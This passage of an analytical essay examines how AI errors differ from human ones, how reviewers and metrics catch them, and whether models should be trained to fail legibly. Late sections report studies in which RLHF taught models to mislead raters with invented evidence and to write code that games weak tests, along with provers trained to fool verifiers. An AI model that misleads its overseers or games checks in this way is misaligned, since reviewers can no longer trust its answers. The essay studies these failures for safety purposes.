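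The profile would be more useful than the index to a company deciding which tasks to give a model, because a model that is good at translation and bad at arithmetic can have the same index as one with the opposite strengths. Morris and colleagues suggest that users would find profiles of practical skills, such as writing or coding, easier to interpret than profiles of cognitive abilities, such as memory. But comparing a model with people doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. If most people fail a task, a model can be far above average and still be wrong 30 percent of the time, which might be too often to leave its answers unchecked.

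They also propose comparing the measured profile with the strengths and weaknesses that users notice. If users find a model poor at something it does well on benchmarks, they may be writing bad prompts, or the benchmarks may not resemble their work.

A profile with ten or twenty categories would miss gaps between similar tasks. *GENSTRAT* (2026) looks for such gaps in strategy games. It predicts a model's result in each game from its results in games with similar features, then measures how much the actual results differ from the predictions, after allowing for chance. The researchers split the data for each game at random and used each half to rank nine models by unevenness. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.57. Measuring how uneven a model is on similar tasks evidently takes a lot of data, and finding where it fails probably takes more.

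People can make some use of information about where a system is reliable. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people used census data to judge whether someone earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI system that was right 80 percent of the time.

| Help from the AI system | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
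| Its prediction and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| Its prediction and confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |

People who saw the system's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did slightly better than the system or people working alone. But the researchers had chosen the cases so that these figures were misleadingly high for half of the system's errors, and people who saw the figures were more likely to follow those errors.

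### How often two judges make the same mistake

Whatever map a company has, some errors will remain for a reviewer to catch. Suppose an AI system and a human reviewer judge the same items separately, and each is wrong on 10 percent of them. If the correlation between their errors is r, both are wrong on this share of items:

0.1 × 0.1 + r × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Only one wrong | AI errors that the reviewer judges correctly |
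|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 18% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 13.5% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in every row but correctly answers twice as many of the cases the AI got wrong when their errors are independent as when the correlation is 0.5. Review therefore works better on alien mistakes, because a competent reviewer who does the task from scratch will rarely repeat them.

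Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call the overlap *error consistency* and measure it with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two judges agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If one is right on a share p of the items and the other on a share q, they would agree by chance on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). In the row with a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 91 percent of items, compared with 82 percent by chance, so κ is also 0.5. κ is 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

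Geirhos and colleagues applied this to people and image-recognition networks. The κ between people and networks was close to zero for line drawings and for pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The networks agreed with each other even more than people agreed with each other.

Those networks are now old, and κ has limits. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that κ ignores which wrong answer each judge gave. A low κ can also reflect unequal accuracy. If one judge is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, κ cannot exceed 0.29, even if the second judge also gets wrong every case the first gets wrong. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) concludes that differences in accuracy explain at least part of the low scores between people and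 networks.

Using a second model as the reviewer is cheaper, but models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied ten language models that judged other systems' output. The ten models' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the models provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Even a different type of judging program may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors of a program built specifically to make such judgments.

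### When people and AI do better together

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested whether the differences between people's and models' errors can help in checking AI. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. People judged, for example, whether a statement was true, whether a model was lying and whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. For each item, they took the most common answer among three people.

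Without help, people were right on 62.5 percent of items and Anthropic's Sonnet on 65.3 percent. On 12.7 percent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0 percent. Human and model errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini, so people added more than a second model would have. The researchers had looked for tasks on which models were right less than 70 percent of the time, and the possible gain would be smaller on tasks that models nearly always get right.

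To get that gain, the office has to know whose answer to choose when the two judges disagree. In the example with error rates of 10 percent, they disagree on 18 percent of items if their errors are independent. If the office settles each disagreement by tossing a coin, it gets half of them wrong. Adding the 1 percent of items that both judges got wrong gives a final error rate of 10 percent, no better than either judge alone. If the office settles 80 percent of disagreements correctly, the error rate falls to 4.6 percent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the same skill would reduce the rate only to 7.3 percent.

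Shi and colleagues tried to settle disagreements between people and the model automatically, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Sonnet's stated confidence was a moderate guide to whether its answers were right. In a pair of one right and one wrong answer, its confidence was higher for the right one about 73 percent of the time. Across 260 combinations of tasks and methods, the resulting answers were on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those of people or the model alone, whichever was better. The researchers had picked the best rule for each combination using the test results, which should have made the methods look better than they were.

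Showing people the model's work made their errors more like the model's. One group saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason. On items Sonnet got wrong on its own, their accuracy was 20.6 percent, compared with 36.7 percent without help. Another group worked through steps that Gemini had set out and often already filled in. On items Gemini got wrong, their accuracy was 21.8 percent, compared with 36.2 percent without help. Both kinds of help raised accuracy on items the model got right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The group helped by Gemini was right on 64.5 percent of all items, about one point more than Gemini alone.

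On detailed but unsafe plans, for example, people judged 89.7 percent correctly without help, 81.2 percent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 percent with Gemini's steps. Automation bias would produce this pattern, which defeats the purpose of having a reviewer. But these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change, because the researchers did not treat them as a controlled experiment.

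People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a test result raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. An AI system that has seen only the same test also gives 80 percent. If the doctor treats this as independent confirmation, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 percent, even though the AI's estimate added no new evidence.

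*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that people who make this mistake benefit from AI help when they and the AI have mostly different information. When their information overlaps moderately, a weak system makes people's decisions worse, though a strong enough one can still help. When the overlap is high, leaving the decision to either the person or the system alone is always better.

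Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that people can guarantee an average improvement if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with their own, but the correlation in Shi and colleagues' data was positive.

A more promising approach is to help reviewers without telling them the model's answer. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict. They also suggest asking reviewers for their judgment before showing them any advice. This keeps the reviewers' errors separate from the model's, but reviewers have to do the whole task, so the office saves little labour.

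### Whether failures form a pattern

A reviewer could settle more disputes correctly by learning where a system tends to fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined whether models make the same mistake each time they attempt a task. They used a standard way to split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all from bias. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance. A model's *error incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

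Hägele and colleagues tested leading reasoning models from summer 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety evaluations. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Incoherence rose sharply when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on the same problem. Larger models' errors were more consistent than smaller models' on easy tasks, but just as incoherent or more so on hard tasks.

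A reviewer can correct a model whose answers are always 3 too high by subtracting 3, but no such correction works for a model whose answers are sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Reviewers can still learn which tasks produce unstable answers, even if they can't predict the answers, and long tasks are an obvious candidate. Incoherence describes the type of error, not its frequency, so high incoherence on long tasks doesn't by itself show that models fail more often on them.

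Some strange failures are consistent enough for people to learn. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* found that many failures that depended on a single word of the question recurred across models. A list of one model's failures might therefore help people check another model, although few reviewers would guess in advance which word matters.

### Checks designed for machines

Many ordinary checks assume that a person did the work. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a system the same question repeatedly in slightly different words and combining the answers, a check that people would not tolerate.

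Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer works best against incoherent errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model picks the right one 70 percent of the time, independently on each attempt. The majority of five attempts will be right 84 percent of the time. But if the model picks the right answer 30 percent of the time, the majority will be right 16 percent of the time. If it always makes the same mistake, the user gets five identical wrong answers and may take them as confirmation.

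Disagreement between attempts is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. Shi and colleagues used agreement across five attempts as one measure of confidence, and it did not solve the problem of choosing between the person and the model. Asking a model to check its own work has a similar weakness because, as Schneier and Sanders point out, the model may invent a plausible explanation for a ridiculous answer. Repetition is also impractical for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, although an agent can still draft the email several times first.

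Long jobs need checks along the way. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) simulated long series of document edits delegated to models in 52 professional fields. By the end, even leading models had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content, through occasional severe errors that accumulated unnoticed. Giving the models tools did not help.

Spot checks would often miss such errors. If 2 of 20 edits cause all the damage, a reviewer who inspects 5 edits at random has a 55 percent chance of missing both. Offices may also not think to look for changes outside the passage being edited, because a human editor asked to fix one paragraph seldom rewrites a table ten pages later. A program that compares the document before and after every edit could flag any such change.

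Reviewers should also check tasks that seem too easy to get wrong. Suppose a system handles 900 cases that people find easy and 100 that they find hard, and gets 5 percent of each wrong. A manager who assumes the system makes most of its errors where people do, and so checks only the hard cases, will find about 5 errors and miss the 45 among the easy ones. Checking 100 cases at random would find about as many errors, but it would also show that the easy cases need attention.

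Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of cases with trusted answers before using several of them as judges, to measure their accuracy and the mistakes they share. A company can use the same approach to decide which tasks to give a system, but a small set can miss rare errors. If a system gets 100 randomly chosen cases of one kind right, the company can be 95 percent confident only that the system's error rate on such cases is below about 3 percent. A jagged system's success on one kind of task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another, so the company would need to test each kind separately. Testing 20 kinds to this standard would take 2,000 cases, and the company would need to test again when the developer replaced the model.

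## Whether models should be trained to fail legibly

Schneier and Sanders suggest building models whose mistakes are more like people's, in addition to creating new checks for strange mistakes. Institutions already have ways to catch human mistakes, such as double-entry bookkeeping and appeal courts, and could use them on machines that make similar mistakes. Schneier and Sanders would adapt *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Developers could penalise a model more for mistakes that are harder to understand.

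Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice. Suppose they deduct 1 point for an ordinary mistake and 3 for a strange one, but notice only 30 percent of the ordinary mistakes and 90 percent of the strange ones. The model then loses an average of 0.3 points per ordinary mistake and 2.7 per strange one. It could avoid almost 90 percent of the penalty for its strange mistakes by making ordinary ones instead, without getting any more answers right. An answer key would help by letting raters catch every mistake, but swapping a strange mistake for an ordinary one would still cut the penalty from 3 points to 1.

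Four training goals could make a model's failures more legible (easier to notice, understand and predict). They are easy to confuse because all of them would make the model seem less strange.

| Training goal | What training rewards | What it penalises | Noticeable? | Understandable? | Predictable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes like a person's | The answer a person gave, right or wrong | Any other answer, even a better one | Often not | Usually | Roughly, from experience of people |
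| Failures that follow human difficulty | Success, above all on easy tasks | Failure, above all on easy tasks | No more than before | Partly | Yes, if users know what people find hard |
| Open doubt | Right answers, and declining rather than being wrong | Wrong answers | Yes | Only if the model gives a reason | Only for that answer |
| Work that a user can check | Right solutions that a weaker checker accepts | Solutions that the checker can't follow, or that fool it | Yes, if the user checks | Often, since the faulty step is visible | Not much |

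### Copying people's mistakes

The best-known program that imitates human mistakes is Maia, a chess engine introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia predicts the move a person would play, while engines such as Stockfish and Leela look for the best move. Its developers started from the design of AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but trained Maia on games between people, with separate versions for players of different strengths. They left out tree search, in which an engine explores possible continuations, because it made Maia worse at predicting human moves.

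Maia predicted between 46 and 52 percent of human moves, depending on the version and on the strength of the players. This is a high rate, because players have more than 30 moves to choose from on average. No version of Stockfish or Leela did better than 46 percent at any level. Each version of Maia was best at predicting players close in strength to those whose games it had learned from. The later *Maia-2* (2024) is a single model that adjusts to the strength of both players. It gave a higher probability to the moves people played than the original Maia did, and the improvement was larger for errors and blunders than for the best moves.

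Maia also has some of the same blind spots as people. Human players tend to favour captures and checks over quiet moves, and to overlook moves at the edge of the board in favour of the centre. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested for these biases in games where Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, with each move picked at random from their two suggestions. Maia preferred captures and checks, and suggested fewer moves at the sides of the board than Leela did. It did not show people's reluctance to move backwards, at least compared with Leela.

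A chess player can easily think of a reason why Maia took a pawn it should have left alone. But *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) points out that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind human moves, so that may not be why the program chose the move. Maia itself fails to predict about half of human moves, so players can't predict its mistakes very precisely. They are also bad at noticing those mistakes when Maia is set to their own level, because it was trained to play the moves that look good to players at that level.

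Developers can make a model more humanlike without teaching it to make human mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), trained vision models to treat images as similar when people do. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's judgments of similarity, then used it to reorganise how existing models represent images. The resulting models matched people's judgments and uncertainty better, and did better on a range of other vision tasks.

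Training of this kind rewards a model for agreeing with people about which things are similar, so it should affect how far the model's wrong answers are from the right ones. A model that groups animals as people do is more likely to mistake a wolf for a dog than for a sledge. In the Dewey experiment, parents lost less trust after mistakes that were closer to the right answer. But these mistakes are also harder to spot, so the benefit to users depends on whether the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

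### Getting the easy tasks right

Training a model to fail mainly on tasks that people find hard is a different goal from training it to imitate human answers. A developer could set the penalty for each failure according to the share of people who get the task right. The penalty would be 0.95 points for failing a task that 95 percent of people pass, and 0.2 for failing one that 20 percent pass. This is close to what Schneier and Sanders propose, but it needs only an answer key and human test results, not a rater's opinion of how understandable a mistake is. The results would have to come from real people, as the car wash question showed.

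If models failed legibly, reviewers would look for mistakes in the right places. In the earlier example, a manager who checked only the hard cases found 5 errors and missed 45 among the 900 easy ones. If training reduced the error rate on easy cases from 5 to 0.5 percent, an average of 4.5 errors would remain there. The same manager would find 5 of 9.5 errors, or just over half.

Almost all of that gain comes from making the system better. A developer could also make failures follow human difficulty by making the system worse at hard tasks. Suppose a model solves 70 percent of easy tasks and 70 percent of hard ones. Raising its success rate on easy tasks to 90 percent helps users. Also lowering its rate on hard tasks to 50 percent would make the model look more human but help nobody, except perhaps by making users check its work on hard tasks more carefully. The weighted penalty avoids this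 problem, unlike a reward for matching the human pattern of success and failure, because it still penalizes every failure.

Even the weighted penalty involves a trade-off if developers have limited time and computing power, because work on easy tasks takes resources from hard ones, where people may most need help. Schneier and Sanders give no example of a model trained in this way, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

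### Admitting doubt

When a model says it doesn't know, users can hardly miss the failure. Whether training encourages such admissions depends on how answers are scored. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, pointed out that tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones favour models that attempt every question, which gives developers a reason to build them that way.

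Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing. A model with probability p of being right gains p − k(1 − p) on average by answering, so it should answer only if

p > k / (1 + k)

With no penalty for wrong answers, a model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, it should answer when it is more likely than not to be right. For a user who wants to rely on answers only when they are at least 99 percent likely to be right, the penalty would have to be 99.

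Training by this rule requires a way to check whether an answer is right. Depending on the task, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) compares the answer with a known one, checks whether two mathematical expressions are equivalent or runs a program on test cases. For some factual questions, a second language model compares the answer with the correct one. It doesn't see the reasoning behind the answer, because that could bias its verdict. None of these methods works for advice that has no agreed right answer. The model also has to estimate well how likely it is to be right, and models' stated confidence has been an unreliable guide to whether they are.

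Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the "hallucination rate" of GPT-6.2 Astra at 59 percent and that of the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 percent, both at maximum reasoning effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

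These figures do not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59 percent of questions wrong. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page that describes the test, defines the rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The firm also publishes accuracy and a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can use these figures to work out roughly what happens in 100 questions.

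| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gives 17 more right answers than Gemini 4 Argon and 15 more wrong ones. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two are about equally useful. If it does twice as much harm, Argon is clearly better, with 44 points to 31. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, after Claude Fable 5.2. If it got 70 of 100 questions right, for example, and gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the rest, it would have about 18 wrong answers.

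The rate ignores right answers, so it can rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. A new version learns the answers to 20 of the declined questions and makes the same 20 mistakes. Because it declines only 10 questions, its rate is now 20 out of 30, or 67 percent. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but would be useless.

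The rate also doesn't show why an answer was wrong. The firm describes it as a tendency to guess, but some wrong answers may come from false statements in the training data, and lucky guesses count as right. The rate doesn't show whether a user would have noticed the mistake, either. An invented date counts the same whether it is plausible or absurd, and the formula has no separate category for a wrong answer that came with a warning.

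The rate also depends on which questions are asked. Argon's was 15 percent in September, on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026), and 4 percent in October, while GPT-6 Astra's changed only from 51 to 50 percent. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Models answer each of the 3,000 questions once, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, whereas many chatbots can search the web. Developers' own figures can be very different. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and then, within hours, 2 percent (Fortune, 2026).

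A low rate on this test therefore shows that a model can often avoid giving a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Users might still find the pattern of refusals strange. Someone who assumes that the same tasks are hard for machines and people could lose trust in a chatbot that declines to count the letters in a word, even though declining was right.

### Showing work that someone can check

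If users can find a model's mistakes themselves, the model doesn't need to detect them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI studied how to train models to write solutions that people can check, using school mathematics problems and models related to GPT-4. They first rewarded a model only for reaching the right answer. It became accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unreadable. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, which is where checking matters most.

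The researchers then trained two models against each other. The *prover* writes solutions, and the *verifier*, a much smaller model, scores how likely they are to be right. In each round, the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with right solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier learns from the sneaky solutions, so a bad argument that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

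After several rounds, people judged the helpful solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original model's, and the prover was considerably better at mathematics. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, although the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover stayed weak. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard to follow.

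The method rewards correct solutions that are easy to check, but it gives the model no reason to make wrong ones easy to notice. In the version that worked best, a helpful solution that the verifier scored above average gained the amount by which it beat the average if it was correct, and lost that amount if it was wrong. Any solution that scored below average lost 1 point. A wrong solution that scored 0.2 above average therefore lost only 0.2 points, less than one that the verifier easily identified as wrong. The training still discouraged very convincing mistakes, because the penalty for a wrong solution with an above-average score grew with the score.

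It also made the model less accurate than training on right answers alone, which the researchers call a *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the original tax at about 20 percentage points (60 percent accuracy instead of 80). They tried to avoid it by training one model, the solver, only to find right answers, and another, the translator, to rewrite the solver's solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answer.

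In Kim and Lee's experiment with small, older models, the solver got 57.0 percent of problems right, and the translated solutions were right 56.9 percent of the time. A single model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3 percent. Kim and Lee note that this model had no room to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap. The larger uncertainty is whether translation helps people, which they did not test. The translator has to write up the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was 43 percent of the time, and a clear explanation of a wrong answer could mislead people more than a messy one.

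A translated solution may also have little to do with how the solver found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility, which lets a reader check a solution, from explainability, which gives an account of how the model reached it. Legibility is enough for catching a mistake in a solution, but to predict the next mistake, a user would often need to know how the model reached its answer.

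Since 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length, mostly by rewarding right answers. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how well a weak model could use the written reasoning of 12 such models. The weak model was given more and more of a solution, from the beginning, and the study measured how often it reached the right answer. The most accurate of the 12, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th on this measure.

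The researchers conclude in their abstract that the best-performing models rank lowest, which overstates their results. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, ranked first and third, and the overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to weak models was only −0.39. The researchers also used only problems that all the large models had solved, so their results show how easy correct solutions are to follow, not how easy it is to find the flaw in a wrong one.

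### The case for legible failure

The argument for training models to fail legibly needs four premises:

1. Users will act differently if they can tell that an answer may be wrong.
2. Replacing strange mistakes with understandable ones reduces harm.
3. The benefits outweigh any loss of accuracy or of other advantages.
4. Developers can reward legibility itself, and not just answers that look right.

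The first premise is doubtful because people often ignore warnings. The driver in the fatal Tesla crash had ignored several alerts, and many of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an adviser they had rated unreliable. Warnings can also be too frequent. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 20, including 8 of the wrong ones. A user who checks those 20 carefully is left with 2 mistakes. But 12 of the warnings are false alarms, and a user who tires of them and stops checking is left with all 10 mistakes.

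One reply is that a system can act on a model's doubt without relying on the user's attention. The model can decline to answer, which leaves the user no wrong answer to follow, or an office can send every case the model is unsure about to a person, who does it from scratch. This reply doesn't help with checkable work, which is useful only if somebody checks it. Even then, the dermatology experiment showed that people who can see the evidence may still misread it.

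Plausible mistakes are a problem for the second premise because users rarely catch them. Suppose a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers, 4 of them strange and 6 plausible, and users catch 90 percent of the strange ones and 30 percent of the plausible ones. On average, users miss 0.4 strange mistakes and 4.2 plausible ones, or 4.6 in total. If training turns the strange mistakes into plausible ones, the error rate stays the same but users miss 7 mistakes. If it turns them into right answers or admissions of doubt, users miss 4.2.

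This defeats the premise as it stands, because making a mistake understandable helps only if users can still notice it. The example also shows that removing strange mistakes does little for safety if users were already catching nearly all of them. It mainly avoids the work of correcting them and the loss of trust they cause. Halving plausible mistakes would prevent 2.1 mistakes from getting through, about five times as many as removing every strange one. A developer who penalises some mistakes more than others should therefore probably do the opposite of what Schneier and Sanders suggest, and give the heaviest penalties to the mistakes that reviewers miss.

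The proposal to train models to make more humanlike mistakes is easier to defend when nobody checks their work. A strange mistake then gets through as easily as a plausible one, and it may do more damage. A clerk who misreads an order might send 12 boxes instead of 10, which most firms can cope with, while a program might send 10,000. Making the program's mistakes more like the clerk's would be worthwhile in that case, although a limit on order size would achieve much the same thing without retraining the model.

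As for the drawbacks in the third premise, imitating human errors makes a model less accurate wherever it could have outperformed people. Stockfish, for example, finds better chess moves than Maia, which imitates human players. Imitation also makes the model's mistakes harder for a human reviewer to catch, because the reviewer is prone to the same ones. Likewise, an engine that shares a player's bias toward captures is unlikely to suggest the quiet move that the player overlooked.

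These drawbacks don't apply equally to the other goals. Muttenthaler and colleagues made vision models both more humanlike and more capable, and Kim and Lee's translator caused almost no loss of accuracy. Admitting doubt does reduce the number of right answers, because a cautious model declines some questions it would have guessed correctly. But the model can still fail on different questions from its reviewer, and the reviewer can see which ones to check. In Anthis and colleagues' terms, users get clarity about where a tool fails, without those failures having to match what they expected.

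### When training rewards approval

The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy, because the most obvious way to measure whether people understand an answer is to ask them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when training rewards answers that people approve of. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. A program trained on human judgments predicted how convincing people would find the argument, and this prediction determined the model's reward. The researchers then gave 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, three minutes to decide whether each answer was right.

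Training made people approve of the model's answers more often but hardly improved the answers. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41 percent of its answers before training and 65 percent after. When the reward was based on users' general preferences between chatbots, the acceptance rate rose from 47 to 70 percent. The trained models defended wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

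In a second task, the researchers trained a model to write programs that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot had checked programs with only two or three simple tests. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often when the model had been trained this way. The trained model's programs were harder to read but contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. If raters were told to penalise unintelligible mistakes, training could easily have a similar result, removing the mistakes they recognise and leaving the rest.

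The experiment used two small, older models, and the people judging them worked under time limits. The reward for programs was also much weaker than it needed to be, because it relied on two simple tests when a developer could easily run more. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current models. But training will tend to teach a model of any size to give convincing wrong answers if they are easier to produce than right ones and are rewarded as much.

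Kirchner and colleagues found the same problem with a machine as the judge. To test their verifiers, they trained some provers only to be convincing, whether or not their answers were right. Against verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size, this attack kept working until the fourth round of training, in the sense that fewer than 20 percent of the prover's answers were right. Verifiers ten times larger resisted it after the first round, at least for as long as the researchers kept trying. A better judge reduces the problem, but surviving a set of attacks doesn't prove that a judge is impossible to fool.

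Rewarding a model for right answers instead of approval removes its incentive to mislead, but can still leave its work hard to check. In the first part of Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, a model rewarded only for right answers wrote solutions that people struggled to check. Training also has to reward solutions for being convincing, but only when they are right. This is possible for school mathematics, where the answers are known, but much harder for questions about a baby's sleep or a business plan, where people's approval may be the only measure available.

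### Which goals survive

Expressing doubt openly holds up best against these objections, because it makes failures noticeable without making them more plausible. Differences between current models suggest that developers could improve it a lot. The right amount of caution depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so a chatbot that suggests films should guess more readily than one that suggests drug doses. Developers should also report right, wrong and declined answers separately, since a model can achieve a low hallucination rate just by refusing to answer.

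Training models to produce checkable work is also defensible, but only if the training rewards correctness as well as clarity and somebody checks the work. This approach suits mathematics, programming and claims with sources better than advice. The measure of success should be how many mistakes people miss in realistic conditions, rather than how clear they find the solutions, because participants in Wen and colleagues' study approved of more answers while becoming worse at judging them.

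Wanting models to fail mainly on tasks that people find hard is a good reason to fix errors on easy tasks first, but not to hold a model back on hard tasks or reward it for resembling people. Fixing the easy-task errors would also bring a model closer to what users already assume about it. This matters because people decide what to use a system for by generalizing from a few answers, as Vafa and colleagues showed.

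Imitating people's mistakes is the weakest goal for a general assistant, since it can reduce accuracy, make errors harder to notice and give the assistant the same blind spots as its reviewers. It is useful when a task calls for humanlike mistakes. A chess student may learn more from an opponent that falls for the same traps as other beginners than from one that never makes mistakes, and Maia-2's developers hope it will help people build better teaching tools.
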